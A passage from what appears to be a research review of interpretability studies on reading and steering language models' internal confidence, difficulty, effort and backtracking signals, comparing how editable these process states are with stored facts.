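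The probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. In Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.58 for semantic uncertainty. A model that has absorbed a misconception may give the same wrong answer every time, so sampling more answers doesn't expose the error. Cho and colleagues found that on ordinary questions, the model's own probability that an answer was true worked about as well as internal measures.

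Probes were most accurate when the researchers reduced the activations to between two and eight dimensions. In this smaller space, a probe could tell correct answers from incorrect ones just by checking which group's average activation was closer.

Cho and colleagues used three kinds of intervention, which support different conclusions. Erasing the signal reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, which shows that the probes relied on it but not that the model did. Distributed alignment search, which swapped parts of the activations between correct and incorrect answers, worked best with one to five dimensions in the five models tested. They counted a swap as successful if it changed the predicted correctness of an answer, which is different from changing what the model writes.

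Only the steering experiments tested the model's own answers. Qwen2-7B-Instruct got 56% of 617 new TruthfulQA questions wrong without steering, 61% when steered away from correctness and 52% when steered towards it. Steering in random directions changed the error rate by less than one percentage point. Five other models showed a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that the direction affects accuracy on these questions, although steering improved it by only 4 points. The direction may not represent correctness in general. Probes trained on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other sets of questions, and training on several sets at once raised this to 0.73–0.91 in the instruction-tuned models. Steering may therefore have made the models less likely to repeat popular beliefs, which would help on TruthfulQA but not necessarily on other questions. The researchers also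 trained the probes on answers they supplied themselves, so the probes may detect whether a statement is true rather than how well the model's own computation is going.

### Steering before the model commits to an answer

Uncertainty can also change while a model writes. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* by trying alternative tokens at each point in a solution and sampling many continuations from each alternative. This gave them a distribution of final answers for every point in the text.

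In one example, a shop sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the question asks for the profit or loss if it sells the book for 25.75. The book cost the shop 27.50 / 1.10 = 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. Llama-3.2 3B worked out the cost correctly but then wrote that it would calculate "the loss". At that word, the distribution over answers shifted sharply from a 3% profit to a 3% loss, and the model gave a 3% loss as its final answer.

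Zur and colleagues steered the model towards the correct answer, starting from different tokens. Steering worked fairly well when it started before the word "loss", but almost never when it started later. Its success correlated at 0.57 with the probability of the correct answer without steering, and the average correlation over four examples was 0.64. As in Shafran and Geva's experiments, steering mostly helped outcomes that were already plausible.

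The timing of an edit can therefore matter as much as its direction. An edit late in a solution may fail only because the text already commits the model to an answer. But four examples from one small model can't show how common this is, especially since the researchers selected questions on which the model was unsure.

They also trained probes to predict the distribution of final answers on ten problems. The prediction error was 0.11 when the probes used Llama's activations and 0.19 when they used activations from another model, Gemma-2 2B, processing the same text. So Llama's activations seem to contain some information about its possible answers that the text alone does not.

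### Where confidence and factual recall overlap

If facts and confidence came from separate parts of a network, we might expect editing them to have different results. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer's activations to predict what share were correct.

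They then used causal tracing, but replaced the vectors for the subject's name with zeros instead of adding noise to them. If the same parts of the network produce both the answer and the confidence, restoring any one internal state should bring back a similar share of both. Suppose that removing the subject lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.2 and the probe's confidence from 0.9 to 0.3. If restoring a state then raises the confidence halfway back, to 0.6, it should also raise the answer's probability about halfway, to 0.5.

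On a sample of 100 CounterFact questions, this prediction usually had an R² above 0.6. When Teplica and colleagues switched off attention and MLP layers one at a time, the match was weaker, with a median R² of 0.33, but better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset.

However, restorations generally affected the probe more than the answer. When the question asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, "Google". The attention heads that carried information affecting the probe to the end of the prompt were often in different layers from those that carried information affecting the answer.

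These results are evidence against a sharp division between where the network stores facts and where it monitors its own performance. Confidence in a remembered fact seems to arise largely from recalling it, so editing either is likely to affect the other. However, some of the overlap may come from the method. The probe reads the last layer, where the answer has almost formed, so anything that stops the answer from getting there will also change the probe's reading. The readings also don't show that the model uses confidence for anything.

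In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence of a link. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature active mainly on known names and another active mainly on unknown ones. The second responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and to the film title "20 Angry Men", but not to "LeBron James" or "12 Angry Men".

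Adding the unknown-name feature to the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model made it refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. In another example, it made the model refuse to answer about a famous player. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, although it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

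These edits were about twice as long as a typical activation, compared with at most 6% of its length in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. They could easily have pushed the model off-manifold, and refusal might be a fallback when something disturbs its computation. Ferrando and colleagues' other test avoids this problem. They changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction d, which has length 1:

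W′ = W − (Wdᵀ)d

For example, if d is (1, 0), the row (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The edited model refused much less often. This is good evidence that the model normally uses the direction when it refuses. It also shows that a weight edit can change a process state by changing how the model produces that state.

The unknown-name feature also affected recall. It made certain later heads attend less to the name, and those heads normally carry facts about the name to the end of the prompt. So a signal about whether the model can recall a fact helps control whether it does. This feature appears at the name, while later layers can still act on it, whereas Yuan and colleagues trained their probe at the end of finished solutions.

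## Can effort and persistence be adjusted through activations?

Some process states regulate how long a model works on a problem, how often it checks its work and whether it keeps to its current approach. As with confidence, a researcher can test these states without knowing the right answer. But a change in behaviour doesn't necessarily improve the answers. A model that checks its work less often may skip useless checks, or it may skip one that would have caught a mistake.

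### A signal of being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal in Qwen3-8B that estimates whether the model's current approach will succeed. Such a signal might both evaluate a computation and regulate it. It would be similar to value in reinforcement learning, which is the reward a system can expect from its current situation onward.

The researchers started with 300 conversations built around a guessing game. The player rewrites a paragraph to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and gets +1 or −1 after each attempt. At a chosen point the player works out the criterion, and from then on meets it on the first try. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the player's turns, and they recorded Qwen's activations as it processed the text.

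They then split the first paragraph after the discovery at the token that met the criterion. The value axis is the mean activation after that token minus the mean before it. For the sentence "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", this is the mean activation over the words after the dash minus the mean over the words before it.

At layers 21 and 22, the axis separated the two groups of tokens with an AUROC above 0.95 on 25 criteria that were not used to build it. This test is weaker than it looks because tokens after the split always come later in the paragraph, so an axis that tracked only position could also score well.

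The results on other tasks are more informative:

- On 455 competition mathematics questions, the researchers asked Qwen whether its answer was correct. Readings just before the reply separated questions on which it usually replied "yes" from the rest, with an AUROC above 0.75.
- Solutions in which the model backtracked had lower readings on average, and the reading fell sharply just before the model changed course.
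- On 225 programming problems, readings were usually higher for a correct program than for a damaged copy. The difference was 1.05 standard deviations when the researchers shuffled the lines and 0.69 when they shortened variable names to single letters. Real bugs were harder to distinguish.

Shortening variable names doesn't stop a program from working, so the axis seems to respond partly to how normal the code looks. The first result is about stated confidence and doesn't show how well the axis predicts whether Qwen's answers are right.

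Jiang and colleagues then steered along the axis at layer 21. Steering towards high value made Qwen more likely to reply "yes" when asked whether a partial solution would turn out correct, and less likely to when asked whether it would turn out incorrect. It also made Qwen backtrack less and write shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. This is good evidence that steering along this axis can control persistence.

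The researchers didn't report accuracy under steering, so this isn't evidence that the direction can make answers better. One of their examples suggests that it may not. The task is to write a program that decides whether one string can become another by sorting parts of it. Sorting "21" gives "12", so the program should return "true" for this pair. The programs written under low-value steering, no steering and high-value steering all return "false". The high-value program has the same faulty logic as the unsteered one, but without the type hints.

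Training can also change the value readings. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest value reading rose from 21%, about chance, to 36.2%. When asked to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the trained models wrote fewer code comments, as happened under high-value steering.

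This shows that changing the weights can alter a process state, as Ferrando and colleagues' weight edit did for unknown names. But after training, the models picked the preferred word 88% of the time, so the value reading can't account for most of their choices. Steering the word's value in the user's prompt also didn't make the original model choose it more often.

The researchers steered only Qwen3-8B. They built a second axis in a model with 49 billion parameters but only took readings from it, so we don't know whether the axis controls persistence in larger models.

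### Setting the length of reasoning

Reasoning models reason at length in writing before answering, and they usually write more on harder problems. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the length of the reasoning is largely predictable before it begins. They trained linear probes to predict the length from the activations at the token that opens the reasoning. The predictions had a correlation above 0.8 with the actual length in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

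They describe this as planning, but a probe could do well by reading how hard the question looks. They therefore built a steering vector from the five difficulty levels of the MATH dataset. If μᵢ is the mean activation for level i, the vector and the edit are

r = ¼[(μ₂ − μ₁) + (μ₃ − μ₁) + (μ₄ − μ₁) + (μ₅ − μ₁)]

h′ = h + λr

The four differences pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99, and were longer for harder levels. Some similarity is inevitable because each difference subtracts the same μ₁, but if the five means were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosines would be only about 0.5. A single direction therefore seems to separate easy problems from hard ones.

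Sheng and colleagues varied λ from −0.2 to 0.2. Negative values shortened the reasoning and usually lowered accuracy, while positive values lengthened the reasoning. The final answer stayed about the same length. Part of the effect comes from the token that closes the reasoning. Adding the vector lowered that token's score, which made the model less likely to stop reasoning, and subtracting the vector raised the score.

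Moderate positive steering also raised accuracy slightly.

| Model | Average of three benchmarks | AIME 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.8% → 52.4% | 28.3% → 29.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.9% → 68.8% | 50.4% → 55.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.4% → 74.7% | 61.3% → 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.8% → 75.4% | 63.8% → 67.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 64.2% → 64.7% | 65.4% → 66.7% |

Most of the average gain comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, so the largest improvement there amounts to fewer than two more correct answers. On the other two benchmarks, no model gained more than 0.83 percentage points. Stronger steering did not improve accuracy further and sometimes reduced it.

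The effect on reasoning length is therefore much better established than the effect on correctness. The gains in accuracy are plausible, since some hard problems need more work than the model would otherwise do. On general knowledge questions and the easiest mathematics problems, the researchers could shorten the reasoning substantially without lowering accuracy, which suggests that the models were reasoning for longer than those questions required.

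### Does making a problem look easy help?

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, steered model activations towards "easy" and got better answers. They first trained probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. For competition problems, scored by how often people solved them, the best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difficulty scores. For school mathematics problems, scored by how often language models solved them, the best rank correlation was 0.58.

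They then used a probe's weights to steer one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on MATH-500, at strengths from −3 (easier) to +3 (harder). Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on problems of every predicted difficulty, with the best results at −3, while steering towards "hard" mostly lowered it.

This looks like a counterexample to Yuan and colleagues' claim that a model's quality signals can't be used to improve its reasoning. Accuracy did improve, but one of the paper's examples suggests how. The problem is to find how many positive numbers have a sum of 96, squares that add up to 144 and cubes that add up to 216. Since 144² = 96 × 216, the numbers must all be equal by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so each is 1.5 and there are 64 of them.

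Without steering, the model repeated the fragment "legitim" until it reached the length limit. With steering at −3, it wrote a short solution with some Python code and answered 64. Lugoloobi and Russell report that steering at this strength shortened outputs and increased the amount of code on most questions. The edit seems to have kept the model from getting stuck and moved it towards a style of solution that suited it. The model can improve in this way without detecting or correcting a faulty step.

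Difficulty is also a different target from quality, because it is a property of the problem and is the same whether a solution is correct or wrong. Steering along the difficulty direction can still change how the model approaches the problem. The result is therefore evidence that steering a process state can be useful, but not that steering an error signal can be. It comes from a single small model, and a comparison with random directions would help show whether the difficulty direction matters or whether any disturbance could break the repetition.

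Sheng and colleagues improved accuracy by steering towards hard problems, while Lugoloobi and Russell improved it by steering towards easy ones. In both studies, steering towards "hard" lengthened the output. Sheng and colleagues' reasoning models could use the extra length to work on the problem, but the longer outputs of Lugoloobi and Russell's small mathematics model were often repetitive.

Another attempt to change perceived difficulty gave less consistent results. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads in the last layer that raised or lowered a difficulty probe's reading. To make problems look harder, they doubled the output of the heads that raised the reading and kept only a tenth of the output of those that lowered it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading for problems of difficulty 3 rose from 2.7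 to 3.8. This was expected because they had chosen the heads for their effect on that same probe.

They then repeated the experiment with a separately trained probe in three models. The edit meant to raise the reading lowered it slightly in Qwen and barely changed it in Llama. In a version of Qwen distilled from a reasoning model, the edit raised the reading by 0.38, but editing other heads with similarly large activations raised it by 0.83.

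The effect on length also varied. Edits that made problems look harder shortened Qwen's answers by 3–15% in the first experiment but lengthened Llama's by 267 tokens in the second. Lee and colleagues suggest that Qwen tends to give up early on hard problems. They did not measure whether the edits changed accuracy, so these results are evidence of some control only for length.

### Backtracking and reflection

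Researchers can also target a particular habit, such as backtracking. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label the parts of reasoning texts where a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or recalled a fact. For each habit, they computed a vector by subtracting the average activation over all the texts from the average where the habit occurred. On 50 new tasks, adding a habit's vector to the activations of three distilled versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made the habit more common, and subtracting it made the habit less common.

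They measured how much of the text showed each habit, and they stopped every response at 1,000 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. The experiment is good evidence of control over style, but it didn't test whether the answers were right.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that vectors taken from a base model, which has not yet had reasoning training, made the reasoning version of the model backtrack. The logit lens showed that these vectors did not directly raise the probability of backtracking words such as "Wait". Vectors from later layers did favour such words but were less effective. Backtracking therefore seems to depend on an earlier state that later layers turn into words.

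Confidence may be part of that state. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied the points where three 32-billion-parameter models reach an answer and could stop. The models reached such a point about eight times per problem but proposed the same answer every time in 84–89% of solutions.

At these points, the researchers asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 9, then computed a direction by subtracting the mean activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. Steering towards high confidence made a backtracking word less likely to come next, and steering towards low confidence made one more likely. A second direction, which separated final proposals from earlier ones, controlled backtracking about as well but had much less effect on the ratings. The two directions were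 almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.03, so directions that change the same behaviour can differ in their other effects.

Cheng and colleagues kept steering the model after an early proposal. Steering towards high confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average, while steering towards low confidence lengthened it by 2,511. They chose steering strengths that kept accuracy close to its normal level. They then tested steering towards high confidence on five benchmarks, starting either immediately or after 5,000 tokens.

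| Model | Immediate: length | Immediate: accuracy | Delayed: length | Delayed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | −8.4% | −0.4 points | −3.0% | +0.4 points |
| R1 Distill 32B | −20.0% | −1.2 points | −10.4% | −0.7 points |

Olmo's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 80.8% to 75.8% with immediate steering. Cheng and colleagues suggest that raising confidence too early makes the model continue past steps where it should have backtracked. Delaying the steering reduces the drop in accuracy but also loses much of the saving.

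*Reflection Steering* (2026) reports a better trade-off in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its method reduced reasoning tokens by 21–23% on three test sets, with accuracy changes of −0.1, +0.1 and −1.5 points. Much of the reflection was evidently unnecessary, but removing it did not noticeably improve the answers.

Adding reflection can greatly improve accuracy when the model would otherwise reflect very little. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model that has one mode with long reasoning and one without. The steering vector was the difference between the model's average activations in the two modes. Adding it in the mode without long reasoning raised accuracy on AIME problems from 19% to 60%. Responses also became longer and contained more words of reflection, and 24% reached the 32,000-token limit.

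Steering along a direction related to effort clearly improved correctness here. As with Dutta and colleagues' steering for direct answers, the vector seems to have made the model work through the problem, which it could already do in its other mode. Reflection words alone don't explain the gain. At half strength, the model used 12.4 reflection words per response, about as many as a version trained with reinforcement learning, but it was 29% accurate, while the trained version was 43% accurate.

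### Editing a description of an activation

The methods described so far build their vectors from groups of examples. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) built one by editing text. It uses a natural language autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written explanation, and the reconstructor turns an explanation back into an activation.

Vitenko took one solution by Qwen3-1.7B and found the 35 paragraph breaks at which the next paragraph began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait" or "But". The method then has four steps:

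1. The verbalizer writes an explanation of the activation at each break. The last part of the explanation predicts what text comes next.
2. The researcher replaces that prediction with a fixed one in which the solution simply continues.
3. The reconstructor converts both versions into activations, and subtracting the original from the edited version gives a difference vector.
4. Averaging the 35 difference vectors, each scaled to length 1, and rescaling the result to length 1 gives the steering vector N.

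While the model works on a new problem, VERS adds N at every paragraph break in its reasoning after the first 256 tokens:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

With α = 1, the strength used for the 1.7B model, the added vector is as long as the activation itself.

The edits had roughly the effect their wording suggests. One test used a single, weaker edit. At breaks where the model had originally written "Wait", the edit that predicted a continuation lowered the share of continuations whose next paragraph began with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, and a random vector lowered it to 94.1%. At ordinary breaks, an edit that predicted doubt raised the share from 8.8% to 35.1%.

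However, the autoencoder captured only about 30% of the variation in activations from reasoning text, compared with 63% for web and chat text. Vitenko also didn't test whether handwritten descriptions would work as well as the verbalizer's. The experiment therefore shows that a text edit can produce a useful vector, but not that the explanations accurately describe the model's state.

The full method made solutions much shorter, at a cost that grew with the difficulty of the problems.

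| Test for Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy without steering | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.8 points |
| MATH-500 | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.1 points |
| 128 competition problems | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 points |

Random vectors of the same length did not shorten solutions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. But asking the model to be concise cut token use by 34.9% on GSM8K with almost no loss of accuracy. When Vitenko mapped N into the activation spaces of larger models, accuracy on competition problems still fell, by 3.2 points in an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.6 points in one with 235 billion.

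This is probably because harder problems need more of their checks. On MATH-500, accuracy didn't change on the easiest level but fell by 8.2 points on the hardest. Other side effects may also have contributed, since the 1.7B model switched to Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the competition problems.

A better method would remove only the useless checks. Vitenko counted a check as useful if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, which happened in 1.8% of cases. In another 41%, the answer was right both before and after. At each paragraph break, a probe could predict with an AUROC of 0.84 whether a useful check was about to start. But switching off the steering when the probe predicted a useful check didn't preserve more accuracy than switching it off at random, and it saved fewer tokens.

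Useful checks are rare, which may help explain this. If 18 of 1,000 checks are useful, a probe with an AUROC of about 0.84 might catch 14 of them, but only by also flagging about 275 of the others. Vitenko also built the vector only from checks that had left a right answer unchanged, and it was almost identical to a vector built from useful checks (cosine 0.98–0.99). The direction controls whether the model checks its work but hardly separates useful checks from unnecessary ones.

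Steering in the opposite direction added checks but didn't improve accuracy. At a quarter of full strength, it raised the number of paragraphs expressing doubt from 28.7 to 53.2 per solution, while accuracy changed by −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.3). At full strength, 55% of solutions reached the length limit and accuracy fell by 5 points.

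## Do facts and process states still differ when the method of editing is the same?

Yuan and colleagues compare an error signal to a thermometer, which can reveal a fever but can't cure it. They conclude that researchers shouldn't expect ROME or inference-time intervention (ITI), which have both worked for facts, to work for the quality of reasoning. But their comparison of facts with reasoning changes the method as well as the target, and edits to facts might do just as badly under the conditions of their steering experiments.

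### What differs besides the target

| | Editing a fact with ROME | Steering along an error direction |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights in one layer | Activations |
| How researchers choose the vector | Gradient descent, separately for each fact | One probe, for all problems |
| Tokens affected | The last token of the subject's name | Tokens throughout the solution |
| Test | Is the new answer more likely than the old one? | Does the whole solution reach the right answer? |
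| Who supplies the answer | The researcher | The model |

Any of these differences could make facts look easier to edit than error signals. The choice of vector alone can decide the result. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction separated invented names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but steering along it made models fabricate more. Rotating the direction by 15° towards one that controls refusal raised the refusal rate on a held-out test from 13% to 60%. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) notes that studies of single-vector steering typically fix one layer and one strength, or choose a few by hand. If steering fails in such a study, the cause could be poor settings or a target that no vector can control.

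How well an edit appears to work also depends on the test. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 95% of the time, independently of the others, so it solves about 36% of problems (0.95²⁰). An edit that made one step perfect would pass a test of that step every time but raise overall accuracy only to about 38% (0.95¹⁹). Edits to facts also score lower on longer tasks, as ROME's low scores on multi-hop questions showed.

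### Editing facts through activations

A fairer comparison would edit facts through activations as well. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAVEL*, a benchmark that tests whether such an edit can change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. For example, they give the model "Paris is in the continent of" and replace part of the activation at "Paris" with the same part of the activation at "Tokyo" from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". If the edit has isolated the continent, the model should output "Asia". With the same edit, it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

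The benchmark has two measures:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the answer changes to the one copied from the other run.
- Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same.

The final score is the average of Cause and Iso. An edit that did nothing would score 50%, with a Cause of 0% and an Iso of 100%. An edit that always turned Paris completely into Tokyo would also score about 50%, with the two measures reversed.

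In Llama 2 7B, the best method was a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) trained to raise both Cause and Iso. It scored 60.1% on new entities and 65.6% on new prompts. Sparse autoencoders scored under 49%. These results are modest, given that the researchers tried every layer and trained the best method on the desired answers.

Every supervised method struggled to change a city's country without also changing its language, though language and continent were separable. *SAEBench* (2025), which applies the same test to autoencoders, likewise aims to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. But inferring Japanese from the new location may be reasonable. A multi-hop test would count that inference as a success, while RAVEL counts it as a side effect.

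*MIB* comes closer to a matched comparison because it tests the same methods on the same models, using both RAVEL's city attributes and intermediate values. The table gives DAS's scores at the best layer, where a score is the share of edits after which the model gave the expected answer. The last column gives a rough floor. For cities, it is the score of an edit that does nothing, since half of the tests require no change. For the other two targets, it is the score for random directions reported in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026).

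| Target | Kind | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | Stored fact | 85% | 83% | 50% |
| City's country | Stored fact | 67% | 64% | 50% |
| City's language | Stored fact | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Position of the right option in a multiple-choice question | Intermediate value | 93% | 91% | 33% |
| Carried 1 in addition | Intermediate value | 35% | 65% | 26% |

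Stored facts weren't consistently easier to edit than intermediate values. The position of the right option was the easiest target in both models, even after allowing for the different floors. The carried 1 was the hardest in Gemma, but these models may not use one, and versions of *MIB* report different scores for it. Scores differed as much within each kind of target as between the two kinds. *MIB* has no quality signal, so it can't show whether Yuan and colleagues' claim is right.

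DAS copies a value from another prompt, but Muratore and Mathis trained a controller that could write a requested value without a second prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, it made the model choose the requested option in 94.8% of cases. The same kind of controller reached 81.7% when confined to directions found by DAS and 34.2% when confined to random directions. For the carried 1, the controller succeeded in 63.7% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

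The researchers could also request a mixture, such as an even split between two options. On average, about 10% of the probability fell on the wrong options, compared with 44% without an edit. An optimised activation edit can therefore control both which answer a model favours and how strongly, at least when the possible answers are few and known in advance.

Facts can be hard to change with the simpler steering that researchers often use on process states. The 2026 forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an attempt to make Gemma 3 models misidentify the caracara, a kind of falcon, as an owl. The steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. Smaller models gave the false answer at some steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave it. The range of workable strengths also shrank as model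 size increased on two other questions, about a capital city and a planet.

This result is a useful counterexample to the idea that facts are always easy to edit, but it is weak evidence about large models in general. Only the smaller models received all three questions. The vector for the caracara contrasted two wrong answers, although the model had to move away from "falcon". The author suspects that larger models recall facts through more redundant pathways, which would make the facts harder to override. Better vectors or edits at several layers might still work.

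### What inference-time intervention changes

Yuan and colleagues cite ITI as a tool for editing facts, but it doesn't write any particular fact. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes, usually 48 of them, and shifted each head's output a while the model wrote:

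a′ = a + ασθ

Here θ is the head's truthful direction, σ is the spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. None of these depends on the question, so the method adds the same vector at every token of every answer. The vector could be built into the model's bias terms, which are constants that the model always adds. Nothing in the vector is specific to scholars or the Earth, even when the right answer is that scholars thought the Earth was round.

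Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Their main score, the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, rose from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. In Vicuna, another such version, truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the main score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the main score by truthfulness shows that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. With stronger steering, LLaMA more often replied "I have no comment", which counts as truthful.

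With the same vector, LLaMA's accuracy on three other question sets rose by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The model evidently had some correct information that it wasn't using, which is the problem Li and colleagues designed ITI to address. ITI therefore changes a general tendency to give true answers, which is closer to a process state than to a stored fact. Its success is evidence against a sharp boundary between editable facts and uneditable process states.

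ITI also shows how much the choice of direction matters. Li and colleagues compared several directions in LLaMA, each at its best strength.

| Direction | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.3% |

In Li and colleagues' experiments, steering along the probe's weights, as Yuan and colleagues did, improved truthfulness only about a third as much as steering along the difference in means. If Li and colleagues had tried only the probe's weights, truthfulness might have looked like another signal that researchers can read but hardly control.

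### How much information can an edit supply?

Researchers specify the new answer when they edit a fact, but they usually leave the model to find the answer when they edit an error signal. The argument below may explain part of the contrast, though it is an inference from these experiments, not a published result.

Choosing one of N equally likely answers takes log₂N bits of information, or about ten bits for 1,000 answers. Flipping a flag with two values, right and wrong, supplies at most one bit. A ROME edit can supply all ten because the researcher puts the answer into the new vector.

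A flag that marks an answer as wrong may supply much less than one bit of information. If the model has picked one of 1,000 equally likely answers, the flag leaves 999 candidates, a gain of log₂(1000/999), or about 0.0014 bits. But if the model has already narrowed the choice to two, the same flag identifies the correct answer.

A fixed steering vector is the same for every problem, so it adds no information about any particular one. If it leads to more right answers, the model must be getting those answers from information it already has.

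One objection to this argument is that the statement of a mathematics problem already determines its answer, so strictly speaking the model lacks only the computation to extract it, not information. The argument therefore applies only to what the edit itself contributes. Flipping the flag could still help if it makes the model check its work, start again or take its second choice, and the model can then recover the answer.

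A fixed vector can work in experiments with only a few candidate answers. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), adding one direction moved probability between candidates that were already active when the model recalled a fact. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that steering along one direction could change yes-or-no answers. The model then sometimes made up support for its new answer or gave an answer that didn't follow from its reasoning. Reversing a wrong yes-or-no answer corrects it, but someone has to know that the answer was wrong.

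Confidence steering also fits the argument. Abstaining or answering is a choice between two actions, and Kumaran and colleagues could control how often the model abstained without making it much more accurate on the questions it answered. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) is a closer test because it examines whether models change their answers when a user challenges them. Steering Qwen3-4B towards keeping its answer cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. The vector controlled whether the model kept its answer but contained no information about whether that answer was right, and accuracy didn't change.

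A probe could supply some of that information, so the researchers steered towards keeping an answer only when a probe predicted that it was right. This raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Qwen3-8B, although the probes had AUROCs of up to 0.81. Vitenko got a similar result when he used a probe to decide which checks to leave alone. In OLMo-2 7B, the vector did no better than a random one.

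Difficulty steering is harder to reconcile with the argument because it sometimes improved accuracy, even though a vector for "hard" or "easy" contains no answers. The gains still fit if the edit only led the model to take more useful steps or kept it from getting stuck.

The argument can't be tested if every improvement counts as proof that the model could already recover the answer. Researchers need a separate measure of that ability, such as how often the unsteered model solves a problem in repeated attempts. If the argument is right, steering should help mainly on problems that the unsteered model sometimes solves. Zur and colleagues found a pattern of this kind, but in only four examples.

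By this measure, the argument doesn't fully explain Yuan and colleagues' failure. Qwen2.5-3B solved most of their problems at least once in 12 attempts, so an edit that prompted a new attempt at the right moment could have helped without supplying the answer. Their direction may not have prompted a new attempt, or the model may have been unable to tell which attempt to keep.

More optimisation hasn't clearly solved the problem either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways to steer a correctness signal in models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Three used trained adapters, including one trained to raise the correct answer's score and one trained by reinforcement learning. All of them changed the output, but not in the intended direction. This is the closest result here to a ROME-style search for an edit to a quality signal.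 It favours Yuan and colleagues' view, though the evaluations were small.

### Fact edits that change how a model weighs evidence

Facts and process states may also be hard to separate because editing one can alter the other. In September 2026, Anand, in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, tested whether editing facts affects how a model weighs evidence about facts that no one has edited. After 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Anand asked about 174 facts whose subjects did not appear in the edits. Each question came with a passage that either supported the model's original answer or asserted a different one. The measure was

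M = log P(different answer) − log P(original answer)

When M is far above or below zero, the model strongly prefers one answer. Editing with MEMIT reduced the spread of M by 38% on passages containing false claims, so the model distinguished less sharply between cases.

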